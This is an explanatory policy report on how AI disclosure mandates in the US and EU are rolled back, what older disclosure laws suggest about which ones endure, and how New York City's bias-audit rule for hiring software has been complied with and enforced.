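# Why AI transparency mandates get rolled back and which ones survive

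## What AI disclosure requirements are and how they can be undone

An AI transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose information about an AI system to the public, people the system affects, professionals who use it, or a regulator. The information may cover how a developer built the system, what data went into it, how it performed in tests, or what has gone wrong since its release. Governments have adopted several such mandates since 2023 and began to roll them back in January 2025. Rollback here means any official act that ends, narrows or delays an adopted mandate, or stops its enforcement.

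AI companies also publish a good deal by choice, and they can stop without any change in the law. A disclosure mandate removes that choice but does not set a standard for how well a system must perform. Under a pure disclosure law, a firm may sell a mediocre product as long as it reports the mediocre results. Supporters see this as a strength because buyers and watchdogs can judge for themselves, and the state need not decide what a good AI system is. Critics answer that the paperwork costs money whether or not anybody reads it, and that it can expose trade secrets.

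### Who receives the information

Some mandates require disclosure to the public. New York City, for instance, makes employers that use automated hiring tools publish a summary of an independent bias audit.

Other disclosure requirements are meant to inform the people affected by a decision. Colorado's law of May 2026 covers "consequential decisions", meaning decisions about a person in a field such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance or health care. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes notice as one of the law's main focuses.

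A professional user or buyer needs more technical detail. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to show hospital users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert. The facts include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The federal health department calls this set the AI "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

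The last group of mandates requires disclosure to a regulator, often in confidence. For example, an executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report safety-test results to the US government.

One law can combine these, as the EU's AI Act does by including duties toward all four kinds of recipient. Who receives a disclosure determines who notices when the requirement is rolled back and what they can do about it. A hospital can demand test data in its next contract, but a rejected job applicant has no such contract. The public may never learn that a confidential report is no longer being submitted.

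### Legal forms, and what it takes to undo each

An executive order, a written directive signed by the US president, is the easiest form to undo. It has legal force only where it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a later president can generally revoke one by signing another. No general law requires a public comment period first. For example, in 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post a notice about workers' right not to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush brought the notice back in February 2001, and Barack Obama replaced it in January 2009 with a notice about the right to organize.

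An agency rule takes longer to undo. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act, an agency generally makes a binding rule through notice-and-comment rulemaking: it publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final text with reasons. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that an agency generally has to repeal a rule through the same process it used to issue it, because the statute's definition of rulemaking includes repeal. Courts treat the postponement of a published rule in much the same way, since a rule that never takes effect binds nobody. The health department published its proposal to drop the hospital model cards on December 29, 2025 (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Its final rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, apart from three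 amendments due on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional audit office.

The agency's reasons must also survive review in court. The statute requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The Supreme Court set out the modern meaning of that phrase in *State Farm* (1983), a case about a road-safety agency that had dropped its requirement for automatic restraints in cars. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect its findings to its decision. The decision fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be attributed to expertise. The road-safety agency lost, in part because it had not addressed the benefits of airbags.

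A second case, *FCC v. Fox* (2009), settled how the test applies when an agency changes its policy. The agency must acknowledge the change, show that the statute permits the new policy, give good reasons for it and believe it is better. It does not have to persuade judges that its new reasons are better than the old ones. According to Bowers and Sheffner, the agency must give a fuller explanation when the new policy rests on findings that contradict the old ones, and it must consider "serious reliance interests", meaning plans people made around the old rule. An agency that once found that users needed certain facts could therefore have to address that finding before dropping a disclosure rule, and buyers who built their own checks around those facts could argue that they relied on them.

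Agencies sometimes lose such cases. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission imposed notice duties on proxy advisers, the firms that advise large shareholders how to vote. It repealed the duties two years later, but in 2024 a federal appeals court set the repeal aside because the commission had explained it poorly (Cooley PubCo, 2024). How closely judges should review an agency's reasoning remains in dispute. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) traces the duty to give reasons back more than a century. Bolinder (2026) wants courts to be highly deferential once they reach the agency's reasoning, which would protect a new mandate as much as a repeal.

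An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause", an exception that courts have read as an emergency measure. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) finds that the administration has used this and other exceptions far more broadly. It cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31% of final rules from January 20 to July 31, 2025 skipped notice and comment. Many of these actions take legal effect immediately. A court may later find one unlawful, but by then companies will have gone months without having to comply, and they probably won't go back and write the reports they skipped.

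A later statute or a court ruling can undo a statute. The legislature has to pass the repeal and, in the US, the president or governor normally has to sign it. These steps protect a law only while a legislative majority supports it. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Congress can also overturn a federal agency's rule by statute, and the Congressional Review Act gives it a fast track for doing so.

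An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. Changing one takes a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, followed by agreement between the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, and, according to Cooley, they entered into force on July 27, 2026. That took a little over eight months, less time than the US health department needed to repeal part of one rule, even though the EU procedure is the most demanding of all on paper. The legal form of a requirement determines who has to agree to change it, but is little guide to how long they will take once they want to.

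### One duty, undone in eight ways

Suppose every developer of AI tutoring software must publish its test results once a year, and a school official reads them before choosing between two products, A and B.

If a disclosure duty was created by executive order, the quickest way to end it is to revoke the order. The president signs a new order, and an official who uses the disclosed results loses next year's without warning or a chance to object. Last year's results stay online for as long as the developers choose to keep them there.

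Repealing a statute or an agency rule has the same effect, but the process is more formal. The official may have some months to object before the repeal takes effect and, if an agency is doing the repealing, written reasons to challenge.

In repeal and replacement, lawmakers remove the duty and put another in its place. For example, developers might now have to tell schools only that a product contains AI. The official would still get a document from both A and B, but neither would include a number that helps in choosing between them. This loss is easy to overlook because the documents keep arriving. A replacement can also be an improvement if the old results were unreadable. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's new law stops regulating "high-risk" systems and adds specific transparency duties and consumer rights.

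A delay keeps the duty in the law but postpones when it takes effect. An official who has to sign a three-year contract this spring can't use results that arrive next spring. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for listed sensitive uses and by 12 months for regulated products, and didn't change the duties already in force. A delay can also leave time for a repeal. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado first moved the start date of its AI law from February to June 30, 2026, and then replaced the law before that date.

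Lawmakers can narrow a disclosure requirement, for example by exempting small firms or asking for two test results instead of ten. If an official wants to compare two AI systems, A and B, but B's developer is now exempt, the official can read about A but has nothing to compare it with. The official also can't tell whether B did badly in its tests or was never tested.

Under non-enforcement, the law's text stays the same, but the regulator signals that it will not pursue violations. A's developer keeps publishing because its lawyers are cautious, but B's developer stops, so the official who expected two sets of results from reading the law finds only one. Agencies sometimes announce such a policy openly. For example, Mondaq reported that the health department's proposal on hospital software included a plan to decline direct review of breaches tied solely to a January 2026 deadline.

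When a court strikes down a disclosure requirement, the consequences depend heavily on its reason. If it finds that an agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or reasoned badly, the law ordinarily returns to its earlier state. The official loses the results, but an agency that merely skipped a step can start again. A constitutional ruling is harder to repair. The First Amendment limits the government's power to order a person or company to speak, and if the duty to publish violates it, lawmakers cannot simply pass the same duty again. A court can also suspend a law while it considers the case, and the official then doesn't know whether the results will ever come.

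Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, threatens a disclosure duty only if a state created it. Federal law can displace the duty expressly or by implication (Adkins and Pepper, 2023, *Federal Preemption*). The official may then find that the duty is still in the state code but no longer binds anyone. If Congress replaces it with a federal publishing duty, the official could get the same results or better ones. Otherwise, the official has nothing to read, and the state cannot fill the gap. A House draft from June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

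### Formal and effective survival

A mandate survives formally if it is still law. It survives effectively if companies also obey it and someone uses the information it yields. Revocation and repeal end both kinds of survival. Non-enforcement leaves a mandate formally in place but can end its effective survival, and a delayed mandate is law for months or years before it produces any disclosures. A mandate can also fail without being rolled back, if companies publish their results in forms that nobody can compare or if the intended readers, such as school officials, never look at them.

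A lawyer can check a mandate's formal survival by looking up the law. Checking its effective survival requires counting the filings, reading them and finding the people who acted on them. The hospital model cards show how much the two can differ. In early December 2026, the duty to supply the cards was still law, but its repeal had already been published, so software makers had little reason to put new work into them. Some makers may keep supplying the cards after the repeal because hospitals ask for them. That would help the hospitals, but it would be voluntary, and the makers could stop at any time.

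### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **July 5, 2023:** New York City begins to enforce its law on bias audits of hiring tools.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs the order with reporting duties for developers of the largest AI models.
- **December 2023:** The US health department finalizes the model-card rule for hospital software.
- **May 17, 2024:** Colorado's governor signs the Colorado AI Act.
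- **August 1, 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force, with duties that start in stages.
- **January 2025:** The model-card duty begins to apply.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **July 1, 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- **August 2, 2025:** The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **August 2025:** Colorado postpones its AI Act to June 30, 2026.
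- **September 29, 2025:** California's governor signs a transparency law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.
- **November 19, 2025:** The European Commission proposes to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act.
- **December 11, 2025:** President Trump signs an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs a frontier reporting law, the RAISE Act.
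- **December 29, 2025:** The health department proposes to repeal the model cards.
- **April 27, 2026:** A federal court temporarily blocks enforcement of Colorado's AI Act, as Scace reported.
- **May 14, 2026:** Colorado's governor signs the narrower replacement, due to start on January 1, 2027.
- **June 4, 2026:** Two House members, one from each party, present the three-year preemption draft.
- **July 27, 2026:** The EU's delays enter into force.
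- **September 14, 2026:** Stan reports on the Senate draft that would override state AI laws.
- **October 28, 2026:** The health department publishes its final repeal of the model cards.
- **December 28, 2026:** The repeal rule is due to take effect.

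## What older disclosure laws show about which ones last

Most AI disclosure rules are less than four years old, too new to show what makes such rules last, but other disclosure laws go back decades. The US has required public companies to report their finances since the 1930s and factories to report toxic pollution since the 1980s. Some of these older laws became stronger over time, while others became paperwork that hardly anyone read.

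Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, tried to explain why some disclosure laws last and others don't. They compared six American cases: corporate finances, mortgage lending, nutrition labels, toxic pollution, union finances and a proposed system for reporting medical mistakes in hospitals. For each, they traced who bore the burden of disclosure, who benefited, and whether either group had a reason to push for better disclosure. Their 2007 book, *Full Disclosure*, expanded the sample to eighteen policies, fifteen of them American.

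### Why disclosure rules tend to decay

A food labeling rule imposes costs on a limited number of companies, which have a lot at stake and a trade association to represent them. The benefits are spread across millions of shoppers, each of whom gains too little to have a reason to lobby for the rule. The political scientist James Q. Wilson described this pattern of concentrated costs and dispersed benefits in regulation generally, and *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, the fifth chapter of *Full Disclosure*, applies it to disclosure. Companies have more influence over what happens to the rule because they monitor it year after year and shoppers don't. They can also appeal to widely shared values, such as privacy and the protection of trade secrets.

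A scandal can overcome this imbalance for a while. The chemical disaster at Bhopal in India led to pollution reporting in the US, and the collapse of the energy trader Enron led to stricter financial reporting. But even then lawmakers have to bargain with the industry, and the first version of a rule is usually weak. When Congress required nutrition labels, for example, it left out restaurants, fast-food outlets and fresh meat. Once the scandal leaves the news, few people keep pushing to strengthen the rule.

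Fung and colleagues call a disclosure system sustainable if it improves in scope, accuracy and use, which is a stricter test than survival. A 1959 US law requires unions to report their finances so that members can spot corruption. Until 2000, a member who wanted to read a report had to visit a government office or order a copy by mail. The main form typically ran to well over a hundred pages and could cost fifteen dollars or more. The system survived for decades, but hardly anyone used it and few members asked for anything better.

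Two kinds of support can reverse the decay. Some of the companies that disclose may come to gain from the rule, and the people who use the information may organize. Fung and colleagues placed their fifteen American policies on a chart according to how much of each kind of support a policy had. The four corners of the chart look like this:

| | Users have organized | Users have not organized |
|---|---|---|
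| **Some disclosers gain** | The rule tends to improve (nutrition labels, mortgage lending) | The rule rarely lasts (hospital errors) |
| **Few disclosers gain** | The rule advances and retreats (campaign donations) | The rule erodes (union finances) |

Some food manufacturers came to support the federal nutrition label because it saved them from having to use different labels in different states and helped them sell healthier products. Companies usually start supporting a rule only after they have adapted to it or once they see that they can't prevent it.

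Users often need someone to interpret the data for them. Community groups used the mortgage reports to identify banks that discriminated and to negotiate with them. In 1988 two reporters at the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used similar data in a series on banks that avoided minority neighborhoods. Groups like these also have a reason to defend disclosure when an agency tries to stop it. In July 2025 several of them sued over a federal agency's decision to halt a rule on small-business lending data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump CFPB's Move to Halt Small Business Data Rule Draws Lawsuit* (2025).

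This theory rests on case histories that the researchers chose, and they judged the support for each policy when they already knew how it had fared. They also acknowledged that such different policies are hard to measure consistently. Improvements can also be reversed. The fifth chapter presents the stricter executive-pay disclosure of 2006 as a success that investors helped bring about. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, told the White House that it could soon propose new rules on executive-pay disclosure. Law360's *SEC Moves Closer To Curtailing Executive Pay Disclosures* describes this as a step toward less disclosure.

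### What people build around a law after it passes

Fung and colleagues mainly ask who gains from the information. Researchers who study policy durability consider laws of any kind and ask what people have built around them since they passed. Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, uses six case studies to follow major US reforms after they were enacted. According to Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, the book's main lesson is that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy. For example, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had shielded them from competition, which left airlines that wanted the old protection back with no agency to ask.

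Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, distinguish self-reinforcing from self-undermining feedback. A law reinforces itself if it creates supporters, or if the advantage of keeping it grows over time. It undermines itself if it mostly creates opponents.

*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) describes several ways a law can fail to build support, including offering benefits that are too small for anyone to fight for or that arrive too late. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937, but the original plan delayed retirement benefits until 1942. Congress moved the date up to 1940 because Social Security was losing support to a rival program that paid immediately.

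A law that passes narrowly is also at risk, because the people it affects may doubt that it will last and put off the investments that would help it last. A company that expects a disclosure rule to disappear won't build a good reporting system, so its reports will be poor and few readers will miss them. Patashnik and Zelizer also cite research by Berry, Burden and Howell, who found that a US spending program has about a 1% chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years. The risk then slowly declines, but it rises when the party makeup of Congress differs from that of the Congress that created the program. Disclosure rules pay nobody, so their risk is probably higher.

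The two accounts overlap a good deal, since an organized group of readers is one thing that can form around a law. They lead to different predictions when companies have spent heavily on compliance but nobody reads the disclosures. Fung and colleagues would expect such a rule to decay, while durability research gives a reason to expect that companies will keep filing anyway.

### Toxic pollution: loosened and restored

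Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the Bhopal gas leak. Factories had to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they released, and the public could look up each plant. The Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and manufacturers opposed the requirement, and a compromise limited which chemicals and companies it covered. Companies could also estimate their releases and change how they estimated them without notice. In 1992 US officials announced that toxic emissions had fallen sharply since reporting began, but some of the drop may have come from changes in estimation methods.

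Even so, the inventory gained both kinds of support. Environmental groups used the data in their campaigns, and companies that were ahead in preventing pollution successfully pushed to extend the reporting requirement to industries the original law had exempted.

In December 2006 the EPA loosened the rules. For most chemicals, a plant could use a short form without release figures if it handled no more than 5,000 pounds of the chemical as waste in a year, up from 500, and released no more than 2,000 of those pounds. Congress restored the stricter reporting in March 2009, and in December 2019 it added a group of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals, to the list of chemicals covered.

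By 2009 people had been using the inventory for more than twenty years, which fits both accounts. But the presidency had just changed parties, and the restoration might not have passed a year earlier. Organized users can keep pressing an issue until an election gives them a chance, which may be the most they can do against a hostile administration.

### Conflict minerals: companies kept filing

Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act made public companies disclose whether their tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors. Supporters hoped publicity would cut off money to armed groups. The SEC issued the detailed rule in 2012, and businesses fought it in court for more than four years, partly on free-speech grounds.

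In April 2017 SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the conflict minerals rule, which is investigating the supply chain and filing a full report on it. According to Mondaq, this relief still applies to the filings due in June 2026. Companies must still inquire where their minerals came from. Yet most have kept filing the full report, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. They had a working system and saw no reason to change it, and the staff statement left them unsure what they could safely drop.

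This outcome supports the durability account. Companies had paid for their systems and kept using them despite little threat of enforcement. In June 2026, however, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump that companies had spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. Their letter quotes the law professor Jeff Schwartz, who found that the filings lacked the information the law needed to work. It also cites a 2024 finding by the audit office GAO that the rule had not reduced violence in the Congo. The economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim concluded that the legislation had increased the looting of civilians.

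The two lawmakers asked the president to end, revise or waive the requirement, which the statute allows under certain conditions. A House committee had voted 30 to 24 in January to advance a repeal bill, according to APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules* (2026), but the full House had not voted on it by June. Repeal would not affect the sourcing rules that customers write into their contracts, so some of the tracing would probably continue.

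### Company ownership: from 32 million reports to 20,000

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021, with support from both parties. It requires companies to tell the Treasury Department who really owns or controls them, so that investigators can trace money through shell companies. Reporting began on January 1, 2024. The requirement covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

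Treasury expected the reports to cost about $85 per business, according to Fortune (2022), or about $2.7 billion in total. Wilson's pattern does not quite fit, because the cost to each company was small and the costs were spread as widely as the benefits. But small businesses already had associations that could organize them. According to American Banker's *Business group asks Treasury to destroy CTA data*, resistance grew as the filing deadlines approached, with complaints about cost and privacy. Courts blocked the rule nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025.

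On March 2, 2025, fourteen months after reporting began, Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against US citizens and domestic companies. On March 26 its financial-crimes unit, FinCEN, exempted every domestic company, so only about 20,000 foreign companies still had to report. Congress had not amended the law. FinCEN relied on a clause that lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators.

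Many people objected, including senators Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, who told Treasury that the change would remove more than 99% of the companies from the system (Whitehouse and Grassley, 2025). The change became permanent on August 14, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended it as relief for millions of law-abiding owners that would not compromise national security (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN also plans to delete what US owners have already reported, as more than 100 trade associations had urged, according to the S Corporation Association.

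Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026. They argue that FinCEN in effect repealed an act of Congress, skipped required steps, and gave no reasonable explanation, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption remains in force while the case proceeds. The statute also remains in force. The National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to strike it down so that no later administration could revive domestic reporting, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. In October the court declined to hear two challenges to the law.

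The ownership reports had organized users. Law-enforcement groups condemned the final rule, according to the FACT Coalition's *Senators, Law Enforcement Groups, and Transparency Advocates Condemn Final Rule* (2026). But investigators had little time to start relying on the database, and most companies had filed at most once. An SEC rule on climate risks was even more vulnerable. The SEC adopted it in March 2024 and suspended it in April because of lawsuits. Companies never had to file under it, and the agency proposed to rescind it in May 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026).

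### When nobody uses the information

Some disclosure rules should end. If nobody uses the reports, companies waste money on them, and being used to filing is a poor reason to continue. Fung and colleagues accept much of this. They found that disclosure policies are frequently ineffective or even harmful, and *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the eighth chapter of their book, counts the millions of dollars organizations spend on failed systems as waste.

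Their work also offers a reply, that lawmakers can often fix the reason a disclosure has few readers. Union members could hardly be expected to study a hundred-page form in a government reading room. Car buyers, by contrast, got rollover ratings as stars, and a 2005 law put the stars on the stickers of new cars in showrooms. *Governance by Transparency*, the book's opening chapter, adds that the policy required the ratings to become more accurate over time. Use can also take years to develop. Congress first required mortgage reports in 1975, thirteen years before the Atlanta series, so an official who had counted readers in 1980 might well have recommended repeal.

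But better design can't fix every rule. A review of the book in The American Prospect lists a "bridgeable information gap" among the conditions for disclosure to work, meaning that someone can supply the missing facts. The conflict minerals rule seems to fail this condition. The Commerce Department itself reported that it could not determine whether the minerals processed by particular smelters had financed armed groups, and a clearer form would not have helped a phone maker find out.

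Company ownership is different because the people who run most small firms know who owns them. The dispute is over whether investigators need 32 million reports to catch a much smaller number of criminals. A few more years of use would have produced evidence on that, which will be much harder to get if FinCEN deletes the data.

### What this implies for AI rules

Applied to AI, the two accounts lead to expectations that are specific enough to turn out wrong:

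1. A rule will find defenders if its readers have organized or can easily do so. Hospitals can lobby for the information they use. Rejected job applicants mostly can't, unless unions, journalists or civil-rights groups act for them.
2. AI developers will divide over disclosure once some of them gain from it. A company that already publishes its test results loses little from a legal duty and may want its rivals to bear the same one. It may also prefer one federal rule to many state rules, as the food companies did, and so support both disclosure and preemption.
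3. A rule is in most danger before it takes effect and in its first year or two. A delay therefore raises the odds of repeal, because it also postpones the spending and the habits that would protect the rule.
4. Rules that passed narrowly, or that one party made shortly before it lost power, will change more than rules with broad support.
5. A rule with neither organized readers nor allies among the companies will usually erode without a formal repeal. The reports will be thin and the regulator will rarely act.
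6. Companies that have already built reporting systems will often keep reporting after enforcement stops, whether or not the reports are any good.
7. A serious accident or scandal will lead to new duties, and lawmakers will write them in haste.

It is harder to predict whether requirements to report confidentially to a regulator will last. *International Transparency*, another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, limits the theory to information that reaches "a broad audience", and only officials and a few others could see the ownership database. The main readers of the ownership reports worked in law enforcement, and the Treasury secretary could decide for them that they did not need the information. These reports are the nearest precedent for safety reports that AI developers file in confidence.

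## New York City's hiring audits and the federal AI inventories: two early rules still in force

Two AI disclosure rules that predate the rollbacks of 2025 are still law. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, and the US government requires its agencies to list how they use AI. Both rules are old enough for a first test of the expectation that a rule will erode, even without a formal repeal, if it has no organized readers or business allies.

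### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two postponements. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation about a candidate for a job or promotion. It applies only if the output serves to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment.

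The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that last phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool fits this definition. A bank that interviews the fifty applicants with the highest scores is covered, but a bank that uses the same software and gives the score no more weight than work experience is not.

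An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and explain how to ask for a different selection process, although it doesn't have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

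Employers objected to the ten-day waiting period while the department was still drafting the rule. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, wrote in a comment posted on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and that the delay would prolong staff shortages. The final rule kept the ten days but accepts a notice on the employer's website, so employers can probably avoid most of the delay by keeping a notice posted there. Another commenter argued that the usual alternative to software is a recruiter who glances at a résumé for ten seconds, which is also biased and leaves nothing to audit. That criticism is fair, because the law requires audits only of the software, and a candidate who asks for a human reviewer has no figures on whether the human is any fairer.

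### How the impact ratio works, and what it can hide

The main result of each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men for an interview. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 for women and 1.00 for men. If a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women.

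US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a guideline, and a low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. But a rejected candidate could cite the published figure in a discrimination suit, which gives the employer a reason not to publish it.

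Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.44. If the tool recommended all 50 women, the rate would be 90 / 150, or 60%, and the ratio would rise to 1.00. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely because it puts every unknown applicant in a single group, but the share was still 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same makeup as the known ones.

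Averages can also hide bias in particular jobs. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million applications that pymetrics, a maker of game-based hiring tests, had screened for 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and statistically significant. The data end in 2022, before the city began enforcing its law, but a pooled audit today could miss the same pattern.

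### What employers have published

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching company websites and job boards. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%). Among the 267 with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

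This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their tool didn't meet the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that a document is missing and nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a violation. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email, but that can't explain the missing audits, which employers must post on their websites.

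Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that auditors said many tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine, because the maximum for a single violation lasting a whole year is $547,500 and a discrimination case can cost far more.

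Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more, collecting 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an audit usually contains many ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, although some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

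The audits were also poor. Some relied on invented test data, including scores from a random-number generator, which don't measure how a tool treats real people. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, but the public version of the audit apparently left out how many applicants were in each group. Such a document could make readers more confident than the evidence justifies, which is arguably worse than having no document.

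The researchers needed hundreds of hours to assemble this collection because the city keeps no central archive, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The law has given researchers data on hiring software that they would not otherwise have had, but it offers very little to a job seeker facing an application deadline.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

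In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

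Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The department had therefore checked employers that were trying to comply and left out those that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and so benefits from strict enforcement.

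The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, to check whether employers renew their audits each year, and to consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violators without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

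These refusals leave the main weakness in place. A candidate who never receives a notice usually doesn't know that software scored the application, and so has no reason to file a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department has that power and rarely uses it.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the department's budget and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the new commissioner's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City Council has also ordered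 a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026). None of this has changed what employers must do. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, describes the same yearly audit, summary and notice.

The same paper describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that draws on New York's Local Law 144. Connecticut kept and expanded the notice to candidates but did not require bias audits, the part of the New York law that produces numbers.

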